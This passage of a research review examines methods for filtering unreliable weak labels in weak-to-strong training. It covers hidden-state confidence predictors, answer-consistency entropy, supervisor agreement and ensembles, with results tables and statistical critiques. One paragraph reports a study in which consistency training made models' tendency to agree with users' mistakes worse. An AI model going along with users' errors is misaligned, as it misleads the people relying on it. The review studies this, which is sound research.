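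The results in the half of the table with overlap depend heavily on two students. OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-13B gained 13.6 and 24.6 points on OpenBookQA, together half of the total gain across all eight students and three datasets.

#### Chess

The chess evidence is cleaner because the training and target puzzles were separate. The hidden-state filter beat log-probability for seven of the eight students, and its average lead across all eight was about two points. Four Qwen3 students did better with the hidden-state filter than with true labels.

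The larger OLMo2 students did much worse with filtered labels than with true labels, by 11.7 and 13.0 points. Filtering gave OLMo2-13B only a fifth of the improvement that true labels did. Since 93% of the selected labels were correct, label errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The filter may have left out puzzles that those students could have learned more from.

For each student, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose the direction of the significance test after seeing which method scored higher, so their p-values are half those of an ordinary two-sided test. With the p-values doubled, none of the multiple-choice differences between filtered and true labels is significant at the 5% level. In chess, the filter did clearly better for three students (Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 14B) and clearly worse for three others (OLMo2-7B, OLMo2-13B and Qwen3-4B). These tests account for chance in the choice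 of test questions, but not for differences between training runs.

The prediction results also suggest that Qwen3-0.6B's chess labels were more accurate than its 6.9% test accuracy implies. The predictor's mean squared error was 0.113. If 6.9% of the labels had been correct, predicting 6.9% for every label would have given an error of only 0.064, and a well-calibrated predictor should not do worse than that. The estimates of 93% wrong labels and a pool of 700,000 puzzles assumed test-level accuracy, so they are too high unless the evaluation set contained an unusually high share of correct labels.

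#### Mathematics

The scores below are for AIME problems, except those in the last row, which are for MATH. One filter used an external reward model with 72 billion parameters, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried it on two pairings.

| Supervisor and student | Unfiltered | Hidden-state filter | Reward-model filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 19.6 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 22.9 |
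| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | not tested | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 27.2 | 27.9 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B | 26.8 | 27.4 | not tested | 28.4 |
| Gemma3-1B and Llama3.1-8B | 43.0 | 51.1 | not tested | 51.7 |

Three of the four Qwen3 gains over unfiltered labels are below one point, partly because the unfiltered baseline was unusually strong. The Llama3.1-8B result is much more impressive. Neither confidence filter brought that student up to its untrained accuracy of 45.8%, but the hidden-state filter raised it more than five points above that. The eight-point lead over unfiltered labels is hard to attribute to chance in the test questions, since there were 500 of them, but it comes from a single pair of models.

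#### Reward models as filters

Reward models are an obvious alternative because they also learn to judge answers from examples, but they use the answer's text rather than the supervisor's hidden states. For multiple choice, Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried two public reward models and a verifier (a model that checks answers), each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used the strongest of the three for each dataset.

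The results were inconsistent. On OpenBookQA, this filter raised OLMo2-13B by 16.4 points but lowered Qwen3-1.7B by 5.6. On SciQ and SocialIQA it hurt most students, perhaps because a bare multiple-choice answer gives a reward model little to evaluate.

The 72-billion-parameter model did better in mathematics. For Qwen3-4B, it beat the hidden-state filter and even true labels, but it was slightly worse in the other pairing. The model is a useful benchmark for selection, but using it is hardly weak supervision, since it was many times larger than either student.

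#### Training in a chain

A better student can become the next supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built such a chain in chess, starting from Qwen3-0.6B and ending with Qwen3-14B. Each new supervisor has different hidden states, so it needs its own predictor.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered labels through the chain | 39.1% |
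| Filtered labels directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels directly from Qwen3-8B | 46.1% |
| Filtered labels through the chain | 48.2% |
| True labels | 40.0% |

The chain added 4.1 points with filtering but only 1.0 without it. It also beat using Qwen3-8B directly as the supervisor, so the last supervisor's larger size does not fully explain the advantage. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not try the chain with OLMo2, whose larger students had gained much less from filtering.

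### Hidden states compared with confidence

Uzunoğlu and colleagues give no AUCs for the rival filters, so their comparison rests on the students' scores alone.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) directly compared models' stated confidence with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of one layer. The best probes predicted correctness better than stated confidence on all three kinds of task. On factual recall and logical reasoning, they raised the AUC by 0.09 to 0.15 and nearly halved the calibration error. So hidden states do reveal more than stated confidence, at least when the model reports that confidence in words.

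Log-probability is a harder baseline for hidden states to beat than stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026), which follows models' confidence through conversations, describes earlier experiments in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated log-probabilities did track correctness. The paper also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction in hidden-state space that predicts accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the one behind stated confidence. These findings fit the chess results, where filtering by log-probability usually helped and filtering by stated confidence often hurt.

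The same review warns that signals of truthfulness in hidden states generalise poorly across datasets, and that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Poor generalisation is the more serious problem for filtering, because the method is meant for tasks without true labels. A probe that learns to recognise correct answers is still useful as a filter.

### The cost of the labels

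Confidence filters need few or no true labels, whereas the standard chess predictor in the design tests used 50,000, as many as each chess student trained on. Someone with 50,000 labelled puzzles could train the student on them directly. For OLMo2-13B, this was far better than filtering with the predictor (54.5% against 41.5%), but for Qwen3-14B, filtering was better (44.1% against 39.9%). A predictor trained on only 1,000 labels still had an AUC of 0.84, which looks like a better use of labels, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not report results for students trained on its selections.

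For multiple choice, they also did not report a natural baseline, a student trained directly on the labelled MMLU data. That student might not have done well. When Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU's auxiliary set, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 36.8% on OpenBookQA but fell from 72.5% to 61.9% on ARC-Easy.

### Choosing a cut-off that limits wrong labels

When the right retention budget is unknown, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose choosing a cut-off with a small labelled sample from the target task. For each possible cut-off, they calculate the error rate among the sample's labels that score above it and add a safety margin:

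upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labels above the cut-off and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds the bound. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To keep as many labels as possible, the rule picks the lowest cut-off whose upper bound is within the chosen limit.

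A chess test of this rule used 3,000 labelled puzzles, a limit of 10% wrong labels and a δ of 10%. The rule set the cut-off at 0.895, and about 474 of the puzzles passed. With that many puzzles, the margin is 4.9 percentage points, so at most 5.1% of their labels can have been wrong. On a separate pool, the cut-off kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

The result is encouraging, but the formal guarantee applies only to a cut-off fixed in advance. The rule tried as many as 3,000 cut-offs and took the most lenient one that passed, so it could have passed by luck. The standard correction divides δ by the number of cut-offs tried. At 474 labels, this increases the margin to 10.4 points, so the cut-off would exceed the 10% limit even with no observed errors. With the correction, the lowest upper bound at any cut-off was about 15.1%.

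Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest trying only about 100 cut-offs. By the same formula, that would shrink the margin by just 18%, leaving the best bound above 12%. They also suggest choosing the cut-off on one labelled sample and checking it on another, which avoids the correction but leaves fewer labels for each step. A larger labelled sample would make either approach more practical, but it would require more of the true labels that weak supervision is supposed to replace.

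## Does asking the same question in several ways expose bad labels?

The hidden-state predictors needed true labels for training and access to the supervisor's internals. A simpler approach is to ask the supervisor the same question in several forms. If its answer changes with the form, the answer is probably unreliable. Guo and Yang built two methods on this idea in 2024, and both usually produced better students than unfiltered labels did. Most of the gain came from one dataset, and the gain on the other three averaged only about one point of accuracy.

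### From several answers to a score

Guo and Yang first create N versions of each question. For multiple-choice questions, they reorder the answer options. For the mathematics problems of GSM8K, they have GPT-4o, a much stronger model than any of the supervisors or students, paraphrase the question. The supervisor answers every version, and each distinct answer gets a frequency p, the share of versions that produced it. The scatter of the answers is their entropy:

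entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

The sum runs over the distinct answers. Entropy is zero if the supervisor always gives the same answer and reaches ln(N) if it gives a different one every time.

The first method, filtering, keeps the questions whose entropy is no higher than the dataset's median, and the student trains on all their versions and answers. The second method, weighting, keeps every question but multiplies the training loss for each answer by a weight:

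weight = exp(p / 0.2) / Σ exp(p / 0.2)

This is a softmax, which turns the frequencies of a question's distinct answers into weights that add up to 1. The 0.2 is the temperature, and a lower value would give the most frequent answer more weight.

In the paper's example, the supervisor answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5% to five versions of a question. The frequencies are 0.2 for "2%" and 0.4 for each of the others, so the entropy is 0.2 × 1.61 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.92 = 1.05, where the maximum is 1.61. The weights come from normalizing exp(0.2 / 0.2) = 2.72 for "2%" and exp(0.4 / 0.2) = 7.39 for each of the others, which gives 0.16 for "2%" and 0.42 each for "5%" and "10%". The student therefore learns "5%" and "10%" equally, although at least one of them is wrong.

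The next table compares this example with other ways that five answers can split. The last column adds up the weights of all five.

| Split of five answers | Entropy | Weight of each answer | Total weight of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Four and one | 0.50 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 3.86 |
| Two, two and one | 1.05 | 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 | 1.84 |
| All different | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

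Weighting therefore gives more influence to the more frequent answers to a question and to questions with consistent answers. But a question with five different answers still has a fifth of the influence of one whose answers all agree.

Five answers can produce only seven different entropies, so many questions tie. If the supervisor is unanimous on 60% of the questions, the median is zero and the filter keeps all of them. Guo and Yang don't state which N they used in their experiments.

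### Steady answers were more often right

With Llama2-7B as the supervisor, the accuracy of the weak labels fell steadily as entropy rose on all four datasets: HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K and the commonsense part of ETHICS, which asks whether the narrator of a short story acted acceptably. The softmax weights were also higher on average for correct labels than for wrong ones.

So the signal contains information about correctness. Guo and Yang show this in charts but don't report an AUC or the share of kept labels that were correct, so it is hard to compare the signal with log-probability or hidden states.

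A consistent answer is more informative when the question has more options and is asked in more versions. A supervisor that guesses at random among four options has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing the same one in all five versions of a question. With two options and two versions, the chance is 1 in 2. Reordering can produce only two versions of an ETHICS question, because each question has only two options, either "acceptable" and "unacceptable" or "right" and "wrong". Reordering can still expose a supervisor that always picks the first option, because its answer will change when the options are swapped.

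### Did the students improve?

The second test used four pairs of models. Llama2-7B supervised Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and Mistral-7B also supervised Llama3-8B. The weak labels were written answers, so a single label gave no information about the supervisor's uncertainty, unlike the probabilities in OpenAI's yes/no tasks.

Asking each question N times also produces up to N times as much training data. Guo and Yang therefore ran each method twice, once with all the data and once with a random sample the size of the original dataset. The table shows the equal-data results as the percentage-point change in the student's accuracy compared with training on unfiltered labels.

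| Supervisor and student | Method | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B | Filtering | −1.2 | +0.2 | +14.1 | +0.3 |
| | Weighting | −4.5 | +3.6 | +9.2 | −0.7 |
| Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B | Filtering | +0.6 | 0.0 | +8.2 | +1.3 |
| | Weighting | −0.8 | +0.7 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B | Filtering | +5.5 | +2.3 | +19.9 | +0.3 |
| | Weighting | +3.6 | +6.2 | +10.1 | +0.3 |
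| Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B | Filtering | +0.8 | +0.6 | +16.0 | +0.4 |
| | Weighting | +0.5 | +0.9 | +7.0 | +1.6 |

Filtering won 14 of the 16 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Weighting won 13 and lost three. These are good records, but many of the wins are small, and Guo and Yang report no repeated runs or error bars.

The paper's results suggest that training runs varied a lot. On MMLU, using all the filtered data instead of a sample raised Llama2-13B from 44.6% to 50.0% but lowered Mistral-7B from 50.9% to 45.8%. Both students learned from the same supervisor's labels, so there is no obvious reason why more of them would help one and hurt the other. If chance in training can produce swings of that size, most of the individual gains outside ETHICS are weak evidence on their own.

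The GSM8K gains are particularly weak evidence. Filtering raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points with equal amounts of training data, but the standard error of such a difference is about one point. The prompt format put the numerical answer before the explanation, so the models couldn't work through a problem before answering. Even students trained on true labels solved only 7% to 13% of the problems, and PGR is too unstable at these accuracies to strengthen the evidence.

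#### The ETHICS results

The ETHICS gains are too large to be noise, but they start from an unusually low baseline. The supervisor Llama2-7B was right on 79.0% of the test stories, while its three students trained without filtering scored 67.2%, 73.4% and 60.5%. Mistral-7B, the other supervisor, scored 89.4% and its student 66.9%. All four students scored below their supervisors, by 5.6 to 22.5 percentage points, whereas students in weak-to-strong experiments usually beat theirs.

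With filtering, the four students scored between 80.4% and 82.9%. The three students supervised by Llama2-7B slightly outperformed it, while the one supervised by Mistral-7B still scored 6.5 points below it. Filtering mostly prevented a collapse in accuracy, so it might help much less in an experiment where ordinary training works.

One possible cause of the collapse is that the unfiltered students saw the two options in only one order. If the supervisor favoured one position, its errors would all have favoured that position, and a student could easily have learned to copy them. Training on both orders would weaken that pattern even without a filter. Guo and Yang did not train a student on reordered but unfiltered questions, so they can't separate the effect of reordering from the effect of filtering.

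The weighted students also trained on reordered questions, and they gained 7.1 points on average, compared with 14.6 for filtering. Reordering therefore explains at most about half of the filter's advantage, unless the weighting reduced the students' gains.

### Filtering or weighting?

With equal amounts of data, filtering did better than weighting for all four pairs on ETHICS (by 4.9 to 9.8 points) and HellaSwag (by 0.3 to 3.3 points). Weighting did better for all four pairs on MMLU, by 0.3 to 3.9 points. On GSM8K, each method did better for one pair, and they tied for the other two.

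Guo and Yang give no reason for this pattern, but the formulas may explain the ETHICS result. If the supervisor changes its verdict when the options are reordered, each verdict has a frequency of 0.5. The student then trains on both verdicts with a weight of 0.5 each, though one must be wrong. Filtering can instead remove the story from the training data.

On MMLU, the shortage of questions may matter more. The student's training questions came from MMLU's validation set, which has only about 1,500 questions across 57 subjects. Filtering out half of them would leave about 13 per subject. The HellaSwag pool had 5,000 questions and the ETHICS pool 6,955, so filtering did less harm there. Llama2-7B was also right on only 40.4% of MMLU's test questions, and a filter may have kept mainly questions from the easier subjects. These explanations are conjectures, and four pairs of models, three of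 which share a supervisor, are too few to confirm them or rule them out.

Using all the data changed the comparison. The table shows each method's gain over unfiltered labels, in percentage points, averaged over the four pairs.

| Method and data | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, equal data | +1.4 | +0.8 | +14.6 | +0.6 |
| Filtering, all data | +3.6 | +1.2 | +14.3 | +0.7 |
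| Weighting, equal data | −0.3 | +2.9 | +7.1 | +0.6 |
| Weighting, all data | +3.0 | +2.5 | +13.6 | +1.3 |

With all the data, weighting performed nearly as well as filtering on HellaSwag and ETHICS. But these students trained on many more examples than the unfiltered ones, so we can't attribute the larger gains to the reliability signal alone. If someone has already collected N answers to every question, using all of them seems sensible, and the choice between the two methods matters much less.

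### Repeated sampling in mathematics

The closest follow-up, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, sampled ten step-by-step answers from the supervisor for each mathematics problem, using the same wording every time. The most frequent answer became the weak label, and the filter kept a problem only if that answer's share of the ten reached a threshold. This filtering was the first stage of a longer method that later reuses the discarded problems.

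| Supervisor and student | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B | MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% |

The paper's text gives 18.2% for the unfiltered Llama 3 student on MATH, but that doesn't fit the PGRs reported beside it. They imply 27.2%, which reduces the gain from about 16 points to about 7.

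These gains are much larger than Guo and Yang's on GSM8K, even though the filtered students trained on fewer problems than the unfiltered ones. The choice of threshold made little difference for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where thresholds of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% all gave between 79.0% and 80.3%. However, taking the most frequent of ten answers can improve the labels before any filtering. The paper doesn't include a student trained on the majority answer to every problem, so it doesn't show how much the filter added.

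Nobody seems to have compared rewording the question with resampling the answer as ways to filter weak labels. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compares them as ways to detect a model's wrong answers. SPUQ, a method that varies the prompt, had a competitive AUC, but several methods that resample answers to a fixed prompt did better. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite multi-prompt entropy as earlier work but leave it out of their equal-budget comparison, so it is also unclear how it would compare with methods that use hidden states.

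One of the AI agents run by Wen and colleagues repeatedly questioned the student's base model instead. It used several prompt templates and both orders of the two responses, and treated stable preferences as one of four clues to whether the weak label was right. The full method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, but how much stability contributed is unknown. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

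### Errors that survive every wording

Suppose a supervisor calculates that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% fall leaves the price unchanged. It will probably give the same wrong answer to every phrasing of the problem. If it does, the entropy of its answers is zero, so the filter keeps the wrong label, and weighting gives it the maximum weight of 1.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several methods detect errors of this kind. They asked models trivia and science questions, sampled 15 answers to each, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested how well each method distinguished correct answers from self-consistent errors and, in a separate comparison, from other errors. The table shows the range of AUCs across four models and two datasets.

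| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Entropy fails to flag self-consistent errors almost by definition, because those errors have minimal entropy. Some correct answers vary a little, so the errors can score as more reliable than those answers. The hidden-state results are more informative because they show that the model's internals still contain some evidence of these errors.

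Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as supervisors improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more, among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A consistency filter would then have more trouble finding a better supervisor's remaining errors.

Models that reason before answering may have the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness for these models than for the 2024 supervisors, which answered directly.

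These experiments repeated the same prompt, and some of the errors might disappear if the question were reworded. There is little evidence on how many would. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that varying the prompt does not raise the ceiling on majority voting's accuracy, because the errors remain just as correlated.

Training on consistent answers can also entrench errors. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) tested this by charting the same data in several ways and training a vision-language model on its own majority answers. Accuracy fell most consistently on chart types left out of the training. Where the majority answer was already wrong before training, notably on scatter plots, training reinforced it. The model supervised itself and trained on only 250 examples, so a stronger student might be less prone to such errors.

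*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) also trained models on their own answers. Its filter kept an answer only if the model gave a consistent one in at least one other format, such as step-by-step reasoning or structured data. In models that tended to agree with users' mistakes, this filter and six other consistency methods made the tendency worse more often than better. That is unsurprising, because a user's mistake stays in the question whatever format the answer takes. For other kinds of bad behaviour, training on the model's own answers without any selection reproduced much of the improvement Africa and Mani saw. This makes it more important that Guo and Yang's experiments lacked a control student trained on reworded but unfiltered questions.

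Asking a different model may expose these errors better than rewording the question. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error.

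## Does agreement among several supervisors mark the correct labels?

Researchers have kept only the labels on which several supervisors agree, combined the supervisors' answers to get a better label, or learned which supervisor to trust, ideally on each input. Filtering by agreement and choosing a supervisor for each input score individual labels, but combining answers doesn't. If combining answers produces a better student, the combined labels were probably better, but this doesn't show that agreement identifies the correct ones.

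All three approaches work only if the supervisors make different mistakes.

### The effect of shared errors

Suppose two supervisors each answer 70% of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58%, and 49/58 = 84% of the agreed labels are correct. If the two supervisors are identical, they agree on every question, and the agreed labels are only 70% correct, the same as either supervisor's labels alone.

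| Supervisors' errors | Questions on which they agree | Agreed labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 84% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
| Identical | 100% | 70% |

When two equally accurate supervisors disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so each label has a 50% chance of being correct. Dropping these labels loses little, unless the student particularly needs those questions. By the earlier rule of thumb, 1,000 labels from one of these supervisors are equivalent to about 160 correct ones, and the 580 agreed labels from the independent pair to about 276.

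Agreement can be stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly, two independent supervisors that are each 70% accurate would be right in 94% of the cases where they agree. But weak models often choose the same plausible wrong option, which reduces this advantage. Adding supervisors also reduces the number of questions on which they all agree. Three independent supervisors with 70% accuracy would all agree on only 37% of yes/no questions, and they would be right on 93% of those.

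Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model rarely repeated a Qwen model's consistent mistakes. This is encouraging, but the Llama model was five times larger, and two equally weak models may well share more errors.

### Keeping only the agreed labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested an agreement filter with two supervisors in the multiple-choice part of their equal-budget comparison. The table shows the students' average accuracy on the five datasets and the percentage-point change on particular datasets.

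| Student | Unfiltered | Agreed labels | Change on ARC-Challenge | Change on OpenBookQA | Average change on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 49.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 70.9 | +0.9 | +4.4 | +0.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 59.7 | −2.1 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 74.1 | −1.2 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 77.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
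| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 82.9 | −3.3 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 85.1 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The filter helped all three OLMo2 students but lowered the averages of the three largest Qwen3 students. Across all eight students, it gained only about 0.2 points on average. Plain log-probability did about as well (0.1 points), while log-probability with five worked examples gained 1.5 points and the hidden-state filter gained 2.4.

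The largest improvement, OLMo2-13B's on OpenBookQA, only partly undid the harm from unfiltered labels. The student reached 61.8%, which was still lower than its score without training.

The losses on ARC-Challenge are harder to explain. Qwen3-4B scored 73.0% before training, 77.7% with unfiltered labels and 78.4% with true labels. Wrong labels therefore lowered its score by only 0.7 points, but the agreement filter reduced it to 74.3%. The filter must have selected questions that were less useful to the student, or too few questions.

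Two supervisors either agree on a question or don't, so the filter cannot rank the labels they disagree on. It could therefore run short of labels if the supervisors agreed on too few questions, and the paper does not explain how it would then fill its budget. Judging by the supervisors' test accuracies, the ARC-Challenge budget was about 46% of the pool for Qwen3 students and 33% for OLMo2 students. A shortage would therefore have hurt the Qwen3 students more, which fits the results. The agreed questions may instead have been too easy for the larger students. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report no AUC or purity for this filter, so it is hard to tell whether either explanation is right.

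The paper also doesn't name the two supervisors. If they were the usual OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the agreed labels were the same for both families of students. Those labels would have been a bigger improvement for the OLMo2 students, whose own supervisor was right less often.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested a stricter filter on images. Their supervisors learned from one set of conditions and labelled images from another:

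- iWildCam: photographs of wild animals from new camera locations.
- Camelyon17: tissue slides from a new hospital.
- FMoW: satellite images from a different period.

Three AlexNet models, trained with different random seeds, supervised a student built on DINO, a much stronger vision model. Training only on unanimous labels gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 49.8% for training on all labels. Filtering raised accuracy by less than a point on iWildCam and FMoW and lowered it by half a point on Camelyon17. Scores typically varied by 1.5 to 3 points between runs, so these results show no clear gain. However, the filtered student had fewer labels than its baseline, while Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the number of labels equal.

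### Combining answers into better labels

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, tried to make supervisors' errors differ by training each new supervisor on what the previous ones got wrong. The method adapts AdaBoost, a classic way of combining weak classifiers, to models that write text:

1. Fine-tune a small model on questions with true answers.
2. Find the answer tokens that it predicts wrongly and give them more weight.
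3. Draw a new training sample in which those tokens appear more often, and train another copy of the small model on it.
4. Repeat for up to five supervisors, stopping early if a new one's weighted error is no lower than the error of the model before fine-tuning.

Each supervisor then gets a single voting weight:

weight = ln((1 − e) / e) − ln((1 − e₀) / e₀)

Here e is the supervisor's weighted error rate and e₀ is the error rate of the original small model. If e₀ is 40%, a supervisor with a 20% error rate gets a weight of 0.98, one with 30% gets 0.44, and one with 40% gets zero. To label a new question, the method generates one answer from all the supervisors. At each token, it multiplies each supervisor's probabilities by its weight, adds the results and samples the next token from the total. For multiple-choice questions, the label is the option that best matches the generated answer.

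These weights are the same for every question, and the method discards no labels. It therefore tests whether several supervisors can produce better labels, not whether their agreement identifies the correct ones.

In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-3B models supervised Qwen2.5-7B. For tests within the training distribution, Agrawal and colleagues randomly split each dataset in half, using true answers for one half and weak labels for the other. For most tests outside that distribution, the supervisors learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones. The MMLU tests used models trained on Math-MC, a different mathematics dataset. All figures are accuracies in percent, except the gain, which is in percentage points.

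| Test | One supervisor | Combined supervisors | Student of one | Student of combined | Student's gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | +2.0 | 59.4 |
| Quartz | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | +3.2 | 88.8 |
| Math-MC | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | +2.1 | 65.9 |
| ARC, hard questions | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | +1.3 | 51.2 |
| Quartz, hard questions | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | +2.4 | 87.5 |
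| Math-MC, hard questions | 33.0 | 37.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | +3.9 | 60.9 |
| MMLU, elementary mathematics | 71.4 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 76.2 | +2.3 | 75.7 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 50.0 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 53.7 | +1.1 | 54.0 |
| MMLU, college mathematics | 33.0 | 37.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 | +1.0 | 47.5 |

The gain on hard Math-MC questions is 3.9 points. The paper's text gives it as 1.17 points, but that is the remaining distance to the ceiling.

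The student improved on all nine tests, and within the training distribution it came within a point of the ceiling. Some of the gains are tiny: about one question out of 100 on MMLU's college mathematics test and three out of 270 on its high-school mathematics test. The results table has no error bars, but nine gains out of nine are unlikely to be chance alone.

The students also trained on the supervisors' questions with true answers. Adding one supervisor's weak labels improved on training with those true answers alone by less than a point, or not at all, in six of the nine tests. Adding the combined labels improved on it by 1.3 to 10.7 points. The drawback is that up to five models must run for every token of every label.

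#### The Bayesian method

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the supervisors' labels as a small sample from a wider range of opinions. The student gives each possible answer an amount of evidence instead of a probability. Evidence of 9 and 1 for two answers means a 90% probability for the first, as does evidence of 90 and 10, but the larger amounts make the estimate much more certain.

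If a supervisor's label is answer k, the main part of the student's loss is

loss = ln(total evidence / evidence for k)

This is the same as ordinary cross-entropy on the student's average probabilities. A label for the first answer gives a loss of 0.11 whether the evidence for the two answers is 9 and 1 or 90 and 10. The method adds a penalty on evidence for answers that the label contradicts, which discourages overconfidence when supervisors conflict. The supervisors' own probabilities also affect the loss, but the experimenters fix each supervisor's overall weight in advance. Like EnsemW2S, the method combines labels without filtering them.

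Cui and colleagues report that the method worked for judging answers to SciQ's science questions and for slot filling, which means extracting details such as restaurant names from a request. But when Jeon and colleagues implemented it themselves as a baseline, it did worse than training on one supervisor's labels in all seven of their text-classification comparisons, by 1.3 to 11.9 points. On ImageNet, it reached 50.0%, compared with 66.8% for one supervisor's labels.

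The penalty may explain the ImageNet result, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Cui and colleagues found that the penalty grows too large when there are very many possible outputs. They scaled it down for text generation for this reason. The size of the penalty doesn't explain the poor results on text classification, which had far fewer classes. Jeon and colleagues' supervisors for these tests also differed mainly in their random seeds, whereas Cui and colleagues wanted supervisors with complementary errors. When the supervisors had different architectures, the Bayesian method averaged 44.2% on the three shifted image datasets, slightly above the 43.4% from weighting them equally.

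#### Help from a stronger model

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tried two ways to improve labels on SciQ. The first was to combine small models trained for the task. The second was scalable oversight, in which AI assistance helps a supervisor judge difficult work. In the second, a small chat model, Qwen-1.8B, labelled the questions with help from Qwen-7B, which was also the student. The researchers guided Qwen-7B with examples in its prompt instead of training it to assist.

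Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains from this work as limited. The oversight experiment also differs from an ordinary ensemble because the assistant and the student started as the same model. If the assistant's help improved the labels, some of what the student learned from them was already in the model it started from, so the improvement would not show that a second weak supervisor is useful.

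### Choosing a supervisor for each image

Agreement can't identify correct labels when each supervisor covers a different part of the task. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) studied this case by dividing ImageNet's 1,000 classes among two, then four, then eight supervisors. Each of the eight covered 125 classes. They could never agree, because each could only assign labels from its own classes. At most one could be right about any image, so a majority vote would be pointless.

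Their method uses the student to choose among the specialists:

1. The student first trains on labels from a generalist supervisor that covers every class.
2. For each image, the method compares the student's prediction with each specialist's output and assigns the image to the specialist whose output is closest.
3. The student trains on the assigned specialists' labels, and the process repeats with narrower specialists.

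The student may recognise a dog in an image without knowing the breed. The dog specialist can then supply a more precise label than the student's guess. But if the student mistakes the dog for a fox, the image may go to the wrong specialist, whose label will be wrong.

Liu and Alahi use a filter to remove some of these errors. They train a separate student for each specialist's area and keep a label only if that local student agrees with the specialist and the main student agrees with the local student. A match within the top three classes counts as agreement. The method therefore scores individual labels twice, when it chooses a specialist and when it decides whether to keep the label.

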